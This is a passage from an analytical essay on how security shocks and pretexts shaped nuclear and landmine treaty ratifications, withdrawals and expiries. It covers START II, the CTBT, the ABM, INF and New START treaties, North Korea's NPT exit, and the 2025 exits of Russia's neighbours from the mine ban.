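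Prospects for ratification improved in September 1998, when Yevgeny Primakov became prime minister and brought prominent Communists into his cabinet. He and his deputy, Yuri Maslyukov, lobbied the Duma in person. On 3 December the Carnegie Endowment (1998) rated the chances of approval higher than ever. Two committee chairmen drafted a ratification law, and Russia's foreign minister assured Washington of a favourable vote by year's end. Disarmament Diplomacy's *START Vote Delayed Over Iraq* (1998) reports that observers expected the vote on 18 or 25 December, and that most expected a majority.

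The United States and Britain began air and missile strikes on Iraq on 16 December. Cerniello reported in *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II* that one of Yeltsin's aides said, "You can forget about START II ratification." The Duma postponed its vote.

The second attempt came even closer. On 19 March 1999 the Duma set a debate for 2 April, and three days later Yeltsin submitted the ratification bill. On 23 March Primakov turned back over the Atlantic on his way to Washington because NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia. The bombing started the next day, and on 26 March he asked the Duma to wait. At a special session on 27 March, deputies condemned NATO and recommended that the government temporarily withdraw the bill. The foreign and defence ministers defended the treaty there, according to Arms Control Today's *NATO Strikes Against Yugoslavia Cloud U.S.-Russian Arms Control*.

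The ministers had a strong case for ratification. Russia was struggling to pay for its nuclear forces, so limits on American forces mattered more to it than before. Eight days before the air war, Primakov had warned on television that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty if Russia failed to ratify, and that a new arms race could follow. The bombing of Yugoslavia did not weaken this argument and arguably strengthened it. As with SALT II, the executive still supported the treaty but lost the votes it needed in the legislature. Similarly, Ukraine's parliament responded to the air war by calling for the country to abandon its non-nuclear status, and President Leonid Kuchma refused two days later.

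### Shock or pretext?

The Jamestown Foundation argued in December 1999 that Iraq and Kosovo were only the latest pretexts for Duma leaders who wanted to avoid the treaty. Four attempts to hold a vote provide a rough test of this claim.

| Planned or actual vote | Western air strikes just before | Duma elected in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Iraq | 1995 | Postponed |
| April 1999 | Yugoslavia | 1995 | Postponed |
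| December 1999 | None | 1995 | Postponed |
| April 2000 | None | 1999 | Approved, 288–131 |

In December 1999, six months after the Kosovo war ended, the outgoing Duma again postponed its vote on START II. The Communists, who held 35% of the seats, opposed the treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Postpones START II Vote Again*. After that month's election, a more moderate Duma approved it at the first attempt, although NATO had troops in Kosovo and had admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Arms Control Today called the Duma's new membership and the outspoken support of the new president, Vladimir Putin, decisive.

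The pretext theory fits December 1998 less well. The leaders who were supposedly looking for an excuse had spent six weeks preparing to vote yes, partly under pressure from Communist ministers. By the following December, Primakov had lost his post and the Communists had less reason to help the government. The strikes on Iraq may therefore have prevented ratification in the only weeks when the old Duma would have passed the treaty. Counts of each party's voting intentions from mid-December 1998 would show whether the promised majority existed.

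### Why START II never took effect

Even a vote in December 1998 would probably not have saved the treaty. Under the draft law published a week before the strikes on Iraq, START II could not enter into force until the US Senate approved a package of agreements from 1997. One of these gave Russia five more years to carry out the cuts. Others clarified which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed. Cerniello pointed out that Jesse Helms, who by then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had already declared his opposition to these.

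The law the Duma passed on 14 April 2000 kept the condition. According to the Acronym Institute, Helms announced twelve days later that his committee would consider no arms control agreement with Russia before the November elections. The Senate never voted on the package. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by its signature of START II.

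Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called Russia's declaration more symbolic than substantive, since the treaty had never taken effect and the two presidents had just signed a replacement with lower warhead limits. The air strikes on Iraq delayed Russia's approval by up to 16 months, but the treaty failed because the two legislatures wanted opposite things from missile defence, as they had before the strikes.

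### The test ban and the tests of 1998

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the Limited Test Ban Treaty left out. It opened for signature in September 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. India and Pakistan are among the 44, and neither has signed. Security shocks can therefore threaten the treaty indefinitely, even in states that ratified it long ago.

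President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told him that two other agreements would have to come first. The treaty had therefore been stalled in committee for about four months when India held nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May.

Clinton argued that the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 made it more urgent to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, thought they showed that American ratification was irrelevant, because neither country was likely to follow an American example. India also announced that two of its explosions had been smaller than a kiloton. Foreign seismic stations had not recorded them, which gave a new example to senators who doubted that anyone could verify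 a test ban.

After about two years without hearings on the treaty, Lott offered a vote at short notice and the Democrats accepted. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it.

Opponents made two main arguments. The first was that Russia or China could carry out very small explosions undetected and gain from them while the United States obeyed the treaty. Supporters answered that such tests would be of limited military use, and that the treaty would add monitoring stations and a right to short-notice inspections. The second was that the United States should not permanently give up explosive testing before it knew that other ways of checking its ageing warheads worked. It had not tested since 1992 and was using laboratory experiments and computer models, which were years from completion.

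Both arguments were older than the Indian and Pakistani tests, which affected the first only slightly and the second not at all. The treaty finished 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, so the tests could have decided the outcome only by turning about 19 senators from yes to no. That is hard to believe, because the vote split nearly along party lines in the year of Clinton's impeachment trial. The best check would be what individual senators said before 11 May 1998, though few needed to take a position while Helms was holding no hearings.

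### Russia takes back its ratification

Russia ratified the CTBT in June 2000, eight months after the US Senate rejected it. In November 2023, Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification. Russia said it was only seeking parity with the United States, according to Time.

That reason cannot explain the timing, because Russia knew about the American vote when it ratified and put up with the imbalance for 23 years. The war in Ukraine and Russia's break with the West were new. In October 2023 a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, ruled out returning to arms control talks unless the United States changed what he called its hostile course. Andrey Baklitskiy, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told Time that Russia's leaders cared much less about arms control than about their aims in Ukraine. Withdrawing ratification looks more like an attempt to pressure Washington than a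 response to a new nuclear danger. Russian government papers from before February 2022 could show whether anyone had planned the step before the invasion.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was not in force, so Russia revoked its ratification without using the exit clause or giving six months' notice. Russia remains a signatory and has not openly resumed nuclear testing.

### The position in late 2026

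The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has 188 signatures, but nine of the states that must ratify it before it can enter into force have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). No state is openly violating it. The United States has accused Russia and China of secret tests at very low yields, including one by China at Lop Nur in June 2020. The treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations recorded an event there, but their data are inconclusive.

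President Trump first threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" in October 2025, several months before his government made its public case about Lop Nur. The public case therefore cannot have prompted the threat, but the intelligence behind it may have. Comparing the dates of the intelligence assessments with those of any earlier plans for new tests would help to show whether the suspected cheating led to the threat or was only used to justify it.

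Short-notice inspections could help resolve such suspicions, but states can demand them only once the CTBT is in force. Senators who rejected the treaty in 1999 because they could not be sure of detecting small tests helped prevent inspections that might detect them. An inspection might still have missed an explosion as small as the one alleged. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. It and other groups proposed this in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

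## Case histories: shocks that ended nuclear treaties in force

When a government leaves a treaty in force, we can check its stated reason against when events happened. Since 1993, the United States, North Korea and Russia have left, suspended or let lapse four nuclear treaties. Most of the threats they named were real, but they had often planned to leave before the events their officials cited.

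### The ABM Treaty and September 11

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Because both were left vulnerable to retaliation, each could expect the other not to strike first. By the late 1990s, many Republicans wanted a defence against a different danger, a handful of missiles from North Korea, Iran or Iraq.

In July 1998 the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress had set up under the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, warned that missiles able to reach the country might appear with "little or no warning". Its nine members agreed that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire such missiles, and that Washington might not learn of the decision for several of those years. If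 Washington learned of it after three years and took another year to settle on a response, it would have one year left to build a defence. Anyone who accepted this estimate would conclude that the United States had to start building before it saw a missile, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited a nationwide defence.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with the commission. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote to a senator on 24 August that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. A week later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, when American analysts had expected only two stages. The rocket failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the launch was the closest thing to a security shock the treaty had yet faced. Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, blamed the commission's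 report and the launch together for the political pressure that ended the treaty.

In July 1999 President Clinton signed a law making it American policy to deploy a national missile defence "as soon as is technologically possible" (Arms Control Today). He then tried to persuade Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska. George W. Bush, then running for president, wanted a larger system. *Bush Outlines Arms Control And Missile Defense Plans* (Boese 2000) noted that he had pledged to withdraw from the treaty if Russia refused to change it. By May 2001 the State Department's spokesman was calling the treaty "outdated" (Boese, *Bush Pushes New Strategic Framework, Missile Defenses*). On 23 August Bush told reporters that the United States would leave "on our timetable".

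The 11 September attacks came 19 days later. On 13 December the United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cites these extraordinary events: "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some had recently shown they would use them against the United States. But a missile defence would not have stopped the hijacked airliners or the anthrax letters posted that autumn.

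The September 11 attacks did not cause the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and there is little sign that they hastened it. In July 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary and a former member of Rumsfeld's commission on the missile threat, had told senators that planned tests would conflict with the treaty within months. The notice period ended on 13 June 2002, and work on interceptor silos in Alaska began two days later. The construction schedule explains the timing of the withdrawal at least as well as the attacks do.

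The attacks of 11 September 2001 probably made it easier for the United States to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. On 7 September, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut $1.3 billion from missile defence and to require Congress's approval for any test that would break the treaty. After the attacks, the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, dropped that restriction to avoid a divisive fight. Bush could have left the treaty anyway, but it would have been politically harder. White House papers from that summer might show whether officials had already picked a date for leaving.

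Bush also gave a reason unrelated to fear, saying that the United States and Russia were no longer enemies and no longer needed a treaty based on mutual destruction. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said that it was not a surprise and did not threaten Russia. This is the less familiar half of Gray's paradox, that states on good terms see little point in arms control.

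The United States built only a small missile defence. It has had interceptors in Alaska and California since 2004, and their total reached 44 in 2017, less than half the number Clinton had planned for Alaska alone. The threat was also late to arrive. Thielmann found that by the summer of 2003, five years after the commission's warning, no emerging missile state had flight-tested a missile that could reach even 3,000 kilometres. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017. The commission's defenders can answer that its five years ran from a decision whose date nobody knew, but that also makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

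Russia took even longer to respond. In 2018 Putin presented six new weapons meant to get past any missile defence and linked them to the American exit. Digi24's *Amenințări și teste eșuate* reports that several have had serious problems, and that satellite images suggest four of five tests of the largest, the Sarmat missile, failed.

### North Korea leaves, almost leaves, and leaves again

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it declared. The Rumsfeld Commission later reported that North Korea had diverted enough plutonium for one or two weapons. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites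 that might hold waste from the undeclared work.

On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal. It cited the American and South Korean exercise Team Spirit, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and what it called the inspectors' lack of impartiality. Team Spirit had started that week, but the two allies had held it almost every year since 1976, with a break in 1992, and North Korea had joined the treaty in spite of it. The inspectors' demand for access was new. They were close to proving that North Korea had cheated, which explains the timing better than the exercise does.

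A real loss of security led North Korea to cheat, or at least made it reluctant to stop. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and collapsed the next year, and China recognised South Korea in 1992. North Korea had lost one protector and had reason to doubt the other. One test of whether a state is using a shock as a pretext is whether leaving the treaty would help it meet the danger. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty passes this test because a nuclear weapon would have helped against the danger it faced. The American use of September 11 to justify leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fails it.

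The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether North Korea's grounds for leaving were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. They could not veto the withdrawal, so American diplomats negotiated with North Korea. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending it. In return, the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force. Under a second deal in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors.

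This arrangement held until the autumn of 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It complained that Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive attack. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

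North Korea's lawyers reasoned that its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had one day left to run. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention suspending one. If North Korea's June 1993 announcement counts as a revocation, it owed a new three months' notice and remained bound until at least 10 April 2003. If the announcement only suspended the notice, the withdrawal took effect on 11 January 2003. Some governments deny that North Korea has ever validly left the treaty.

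The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. At their meeting in the spring of 2003, the chairman held on to North Korea's nameplate, which avoided a debate about whether to display it. In October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the UN Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. North Korea now has several dozen warheads. No country has attacked it, but heavy sanctions have helped to keep it poor, and the two reactors it was promised in 1994 were never finished.

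### The INF Treaty and two worries at once

The American case against Russia under the INF Treaty built up slowly. Russia began flight-testing a cruise missile called the 9M729 around 2008. American officials suspected a violation by 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and made it public in July 2014. Russia had deployed the missile by 2017.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had hidden what the 9M729 missile could do. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range, though either kind of test might have looked lawful alone.

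Russia denied the charge and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. Later reports from Ukraine support the American charge. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country more than 20 times in a few months, and Ukrainian officials traced one flight of over 1,200 kilometres.

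President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, saying of the Russians, "They've been violating it for many years." This was true, but a violation that old cannot by itself explain the timing of the withdrawal. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, citing the Russian missile as the extraordinary event that justified withdrawal, and the exit took effect on 2 August.

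In April 2018 John Bolton became national security adviser. He had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave the treaty unless countries such as China and Iran joined it. Military concern about China had also grown. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. But General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that summer that the treaty did not stop the United States from meeting any current military need, because aircraft and ships could carry missiles of the same range.

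A small calculation shows how the Russian and Chinese problems could combine. Let B be the value of the rival's restraint and q the chance that the rival is really showing it. Let C be the cost of a state's own limits when it faces that rival, and O their cost when it faces outsiders. The treaty is worth keeping if

*q × B ≥ C + O*

If B = 10, C = 3, O = 2 and q = 0.9, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the state stays. If cheating cuts q to 0.6, the left side falls to 6 and the state still stays. If instead an outsider's build-up raises O to 5 while q remains 0.9, the right side rises to 8 and the state still stays. If both happen, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8, so the state leaves. Selva's testimony implies that O was still small. If so, Russian cheating or a new adviser's long-held opinion must explain more of the decision to leave.

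The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after it left the INF Treaty, and in April 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. It has not persuaded China to accept limits. Russia also became free to deploy missiles the treaty had banned, and it did not have to give up its 9M729 missile.

Putin had promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said Russia no longer felt bound by this restraint, citing American launchers in the Philippines, Denmark and Australia. The United States had sent launchers to all three countries, at least for exercises. But Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city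 of Dnipro in November 2024, so the announcement mostly confirmed a change Russia had already made.

### New START: from suspension to expiry

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, not a security dispute. When the United States wanted to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in America. In January 2023 the State Department formally found Russia in violation of the treaty.

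Putin suspended New START on 21 February 2023, though the treaty had no provision for suspension. He said the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while asking to inspect its nuclear sites. He also complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help and that the treaty did not cover British and French nuclear weapons. Russia's foreign ministry said the country would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

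Russia's complaint about attacks on its bombers has some substance. Ukrainian drones struck the base at Engels in December 2022, and New START inspectors do learn where bombers are. But Russia had already been keeping inspectors out for four months by then. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine carried out a much worse attack, launching drones from trucks inside Russia and destroying about ten bombers, by American estimates. Less than four months later, Putin offered to extend the treaty's limits. This suggests that the strikes had not made the limits intolerable to Russia, although his offer did not bring the inspectors back.

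The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* interprets Russia's suspension of New START as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. This better explains why Russia stopped inspections, which the United States valued, but kept the limits, which also protected Russia from an American build-up. On this interpretation, the shock behind the suspension was a war that Russia itself had started.

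In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump told reporters the next month that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. By January he had told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires" (quoted in Devyatkin, 2026). On the treaty's last day there was a report that the two governments had agreed to act in good faith and discuss an update over the next six months (Albertson, 2026, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*). Later that day Trump called for a new treaty instead, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

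American officials gave China as the main reason. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. Some American politicians thought that even one more year of limits would hinder a response to China's build-up, according to Gulf Today (2026). Another year of limits would have stopped the United States from putting stored warheads back on its existing missiles, which is the quicker way to expand its deployed arsenal, but it would not have delayed the new American missiles and submarines, which are still years from service.

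The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia was still observing the limits for the time being. Without inspections or data exchanges, Washington has to use satellites and other intelligence to judge whether this is true. In August a source told Kommersant (2026) that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

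On 1 October, Putin said that the United States, not Russia, had left the arms control agreements (RIA Novosti, 2026). The United States did formally withdraw from the ABM and INF treaties, but his account omits Russia's 9M729 missile and his own suspension of New START.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in their declaration (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), but set no date for it and announced no talks on limits. China has consistently refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

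### Slow threats, outsiders and what leaving brought

| Exit | Sudden event shortly before | Main source of the threat | What the state got |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | The September 11 attacks, after the policy was set | Outsiders | A small missile defence |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | The end of oil deliveries | The United States, a fellow member | Nuclear weapons and heavy sanctions |
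| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | None | Russia, its partner, and China, an outsider | New missiles, but no limits on China |
| Russia, New START suspension, 2023 | Strikes on bomber bases, after it had barred inspectors | The United States, its partner, through the war in Ukraine | No inspections, but no end to Western aid |
| United States, New START expiry, 2026 | None | China, an outsider | Freedom to add warheads, but so far no new treaty |

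For most of these exits, officials' statements gave better warning than crises did. Bush had threatened to leave the ABM Treaty more than a year before September 11, and Bolton had argued against the INF Treaty seven years before he was in a position to help end it. North Korea is the clearest case of a quick reaction. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT about two months after losing its oil shipments, but its secret enrichment programme had begun before the shipments stopped.

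Threats from states outside a treaty are especially damaging to it because a treaty partner's compliance does nothing to reduce them. Russia could have destroyed every 9M729 missile, and China would still have had just as many missiles. The obvious remedy is to bring the outside state into the treaty, but it is difficult to agree on terms. Equal limits would allow China to build up to the American and Russian level, while limits near today's numbers would fix it in third place, as the Washington Naval Treaty did to Japan.

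The states that left built what they wanted on their own, but they were much less successful at getting anything that required another government's consent. North Korea won its largest concessions from the United States in 1993 and 1994, after it had given notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but before it had left. Once it was out, it had a bomb to bargain with but could no longer offer to stay in the treaty in exchange for concessions.

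## Russia's neighbours after 2022: same shock, different choices

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Mine Ban Convention had 166 members when they met in December 2025, and only eight of them have a land border with Russia. Five of the eight (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have now left. Ukraine claims to have suspended the convention. Norway and Russia's ally Belarus have stayed. None of the other 158 members has left.

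A natural experiment is an event that affects some people and spares others more or less at random, without anyone having arranged it for research. In arms control, the invasion of Ukraine comes closest to one, but the resemblance is weak. Geography determined which states had most to fear, and those states also have other things in common.

Still, the pattern is hard to explain as luck. If location had nothing to do with leaving, the chance that all five leavers would come from those eight members would be about 1 in 18 million. That figure overstates the evidence because the five acted together. If we count only two decisions, one by Poland and the Baltic states and one by Finland, the chance is (8/166) × (7/165), or about 1 in 490.

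### How the five left

On 18 March 2025 the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wrote in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, that they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces. Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April.

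Parliaments put up little resistance to leaving the Ottawa Convention. Latvia's voted 66 to 14 to withdraw, with all the opposing votes coming from two parties (The Baltic Times, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). In Lithuania, where 85 votes were needed, 107 members voted in favour, three abstained and nobody voted against (Meduza, *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty*, 2025). Poland's lower house approved withdrawal by 413 votes to 15 (Bereziuk, *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). The Estonian and Finnish parliaments also agreed to leave.

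The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each exit took effect six months later.

Lithuania gave the fullest military reasoning in its notice under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Its government argued that anti-personnel mines would restrict an invader's movement, strengthen physical barriers, and tire and frighten enemy soldiers. It also pointed out that Ukraine's membership in the convention had not kept Russian mines off Ukrainian soil. Latvia wrote that alternatives could not replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Finland's notice is much shorter, referring to preparations for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" without naming Russia.

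Most of the five seem to want mines as well as the right to own them. Poland announced in March 2026 that it would acquire 14.7 million mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). That is about 23 per metre of its roughly 630-kilometre border with Russia and Belarus, though Polish officials have also talked of exporting some to allies. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists Finland, Latvia and Lithuania as intending to develop or acquire mines. Estonia is not on that list, so its exit may have been mainly a signal.

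Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous, as mines do. Lithuania's exit took effect in March 2025 and was the first by any member. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined, so the fact that only Lithuania left is weak evidence of how frightened each country was.

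By early December 2026, no other state had left the mine ban, and none of the five that left had reversed its decision. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in 2025 and 2026, and the treaty now has 162 members.

### Why it took three years

The five states left after 2022, later than we might expect if the invasion alone had driven them out. Ordinary government business explains some of the delay, but two later developments probably mattered too.

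One influence on Russia's neighbours was the fighting in Ukraine in 2023. After a rout in the autumn of 2022, Russian forces had built a fortified belt more than 800 kilometres long across southern Ukraine, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. The belt did much to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive the following summer, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026). This suggested to Russia's neighbours a way to slow the kind of attack that the 2022 invasion had shown was possible. In 2024 the Baltic states agreed to build their own defensive belt, up to 50 kilometres deep. Their plans include anti-personnel mines, which they would lay only once fighting had begun.

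The other cause was doubt about the United States. Liang (2025) noted in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that the ministers' announcement followed American doubts about collective defence as well as three years of war. A state that expects allies to arrive late, or not at all, has to hold its ground for longer. Cabinet papers from 2024 would help separate these causes. If the Baltic governments had decided to leave before the American election that November, doubts about Washington cannot have been decisive.

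### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the Mine Ban Convention in 2005. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on leaving it. But Article 20(3) of the convention prevents a withdrawal from taking effect during a war, so Ukraine would have remained bound until the war ended.

Within three weeks the plan had changed. Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that parliament voted, with 299 deputies in favour, to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression completely stops. The one-sentence notice in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) declares a suspension from 17 July under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and gives no reasons.

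Ukraine's suspension law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the rule on changed circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The Ukrainian foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the current circumstances when Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty. This argument is weak because the negotiators wrote Article 20(3) of that treaty specifically for members at war. Article 62 also requires that the change radically transform the state's remaining obligations, and Ukraine's situation, like most security shocks, does not meet that test.

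Russia's use of mines does not give Ukraine legal grounds to set aside the Ottawa Convention. Russia never joined the convention, so it has not broken it. Even if it had, the law of treaties would not let Ukraine set aside a humanitarian treaty because another state had breached it, as Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* explains.

Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine did not attend. It has continued to produce and use mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones, and has faced few consequences. In 2025 it received 28% of the world's funding for mine clearance and related work,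 according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

So the ruling protected the rule for other members without changing what Ukraine does. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's neighbours learned from its position that they should leave while still at peace. The four ministers made their recommendation in March, months before Ukraine announced its suspension, but by then Ukraine had been at war and legally bound for three years.

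### Norway and the members farther away

Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said on 2 April 2025 that he regretted Finland's plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention (Government of Norway, *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Finland considering withdrawal*, 2025). According to UNN's *Norway does not plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention*, he favoured staying because he thought weaker commitments would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines, and because, he said, Norway's modern defences meant it did not need mines.

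Canada also stayed, although it leads the NATO force in Latvia and its soldiers might have to fight beside Latvian minefields. The Canadian government regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia. Canada still calls the mine ban "a core priority", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

| State | Land border with Russia and Belarus | Geography | In NATO since | Earlier mine stocks | Domestic politics | Outcome |
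|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | About 290 km | Small, little room to retreat | 2004 | Very small | Parliament approved exit | Left 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | About 450 km | Small, little room to retreat | 2004 | Small, gone by 2010 | 66–14 for exit | Left 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | About 950 km | Small, between Belarus and Kaliningrad | 2004 | Small | 107–0 for exit | Left 27 December 2025 |
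| Finland | About 1,340 km | Large, long forested border | 2023 | Over a million, gone by 2015 | Parliament approved exit | Left 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | About 630 km | Large, mostly open plain | 1999 | Last ones gone by 2016 | 413–15 for exit | Left 20 February 2026 |
| Norway | About 200 km | Arctic border, far from the main cities | 1949 | Gone in the 1990s | Government defended the ban | Stayed |
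| Ukraine | About 3,000 km | Large, at war on its own soil | Not a member | Very large, some left | 299 votes for suspension | Claimed suspension |
| Canada | None | An ocean away | 1949 | 92,551, gone by 1997 | Government defended the ban | Stayed |

Alliance protection does not explain which states left the mine ban. All five that left belong to NATO, but so does Norway, which stayed, and Finland gave up the ban two years after it gained NATO's guarantee. Past stockpiles do not explain it either, because Finland had destroyed over a million mines and the Baltic states had destroyed few, yet all four left.

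The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty had all been slow to join. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Finland in 2012. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012. By contrast, Norway hosted the conference that finished the text in September 1997, and Canada ratified the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Late joining may show a weaker attachment to the ban, but some of these states probably hesitated because they already feared Russia. In that case, the same fear would help explain both why they joined late and why they left.

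In the formula for the INF Treaty, a state weighed its rival's restraint against the cost of its own limits. The mine ban never restrained Russia, so a member can stay only for other reasons, such as protecting civilians and keeping its reputation. Call their value *H*, and call the military cost of having no mines *C*. The state stays if

*H ≥ C*

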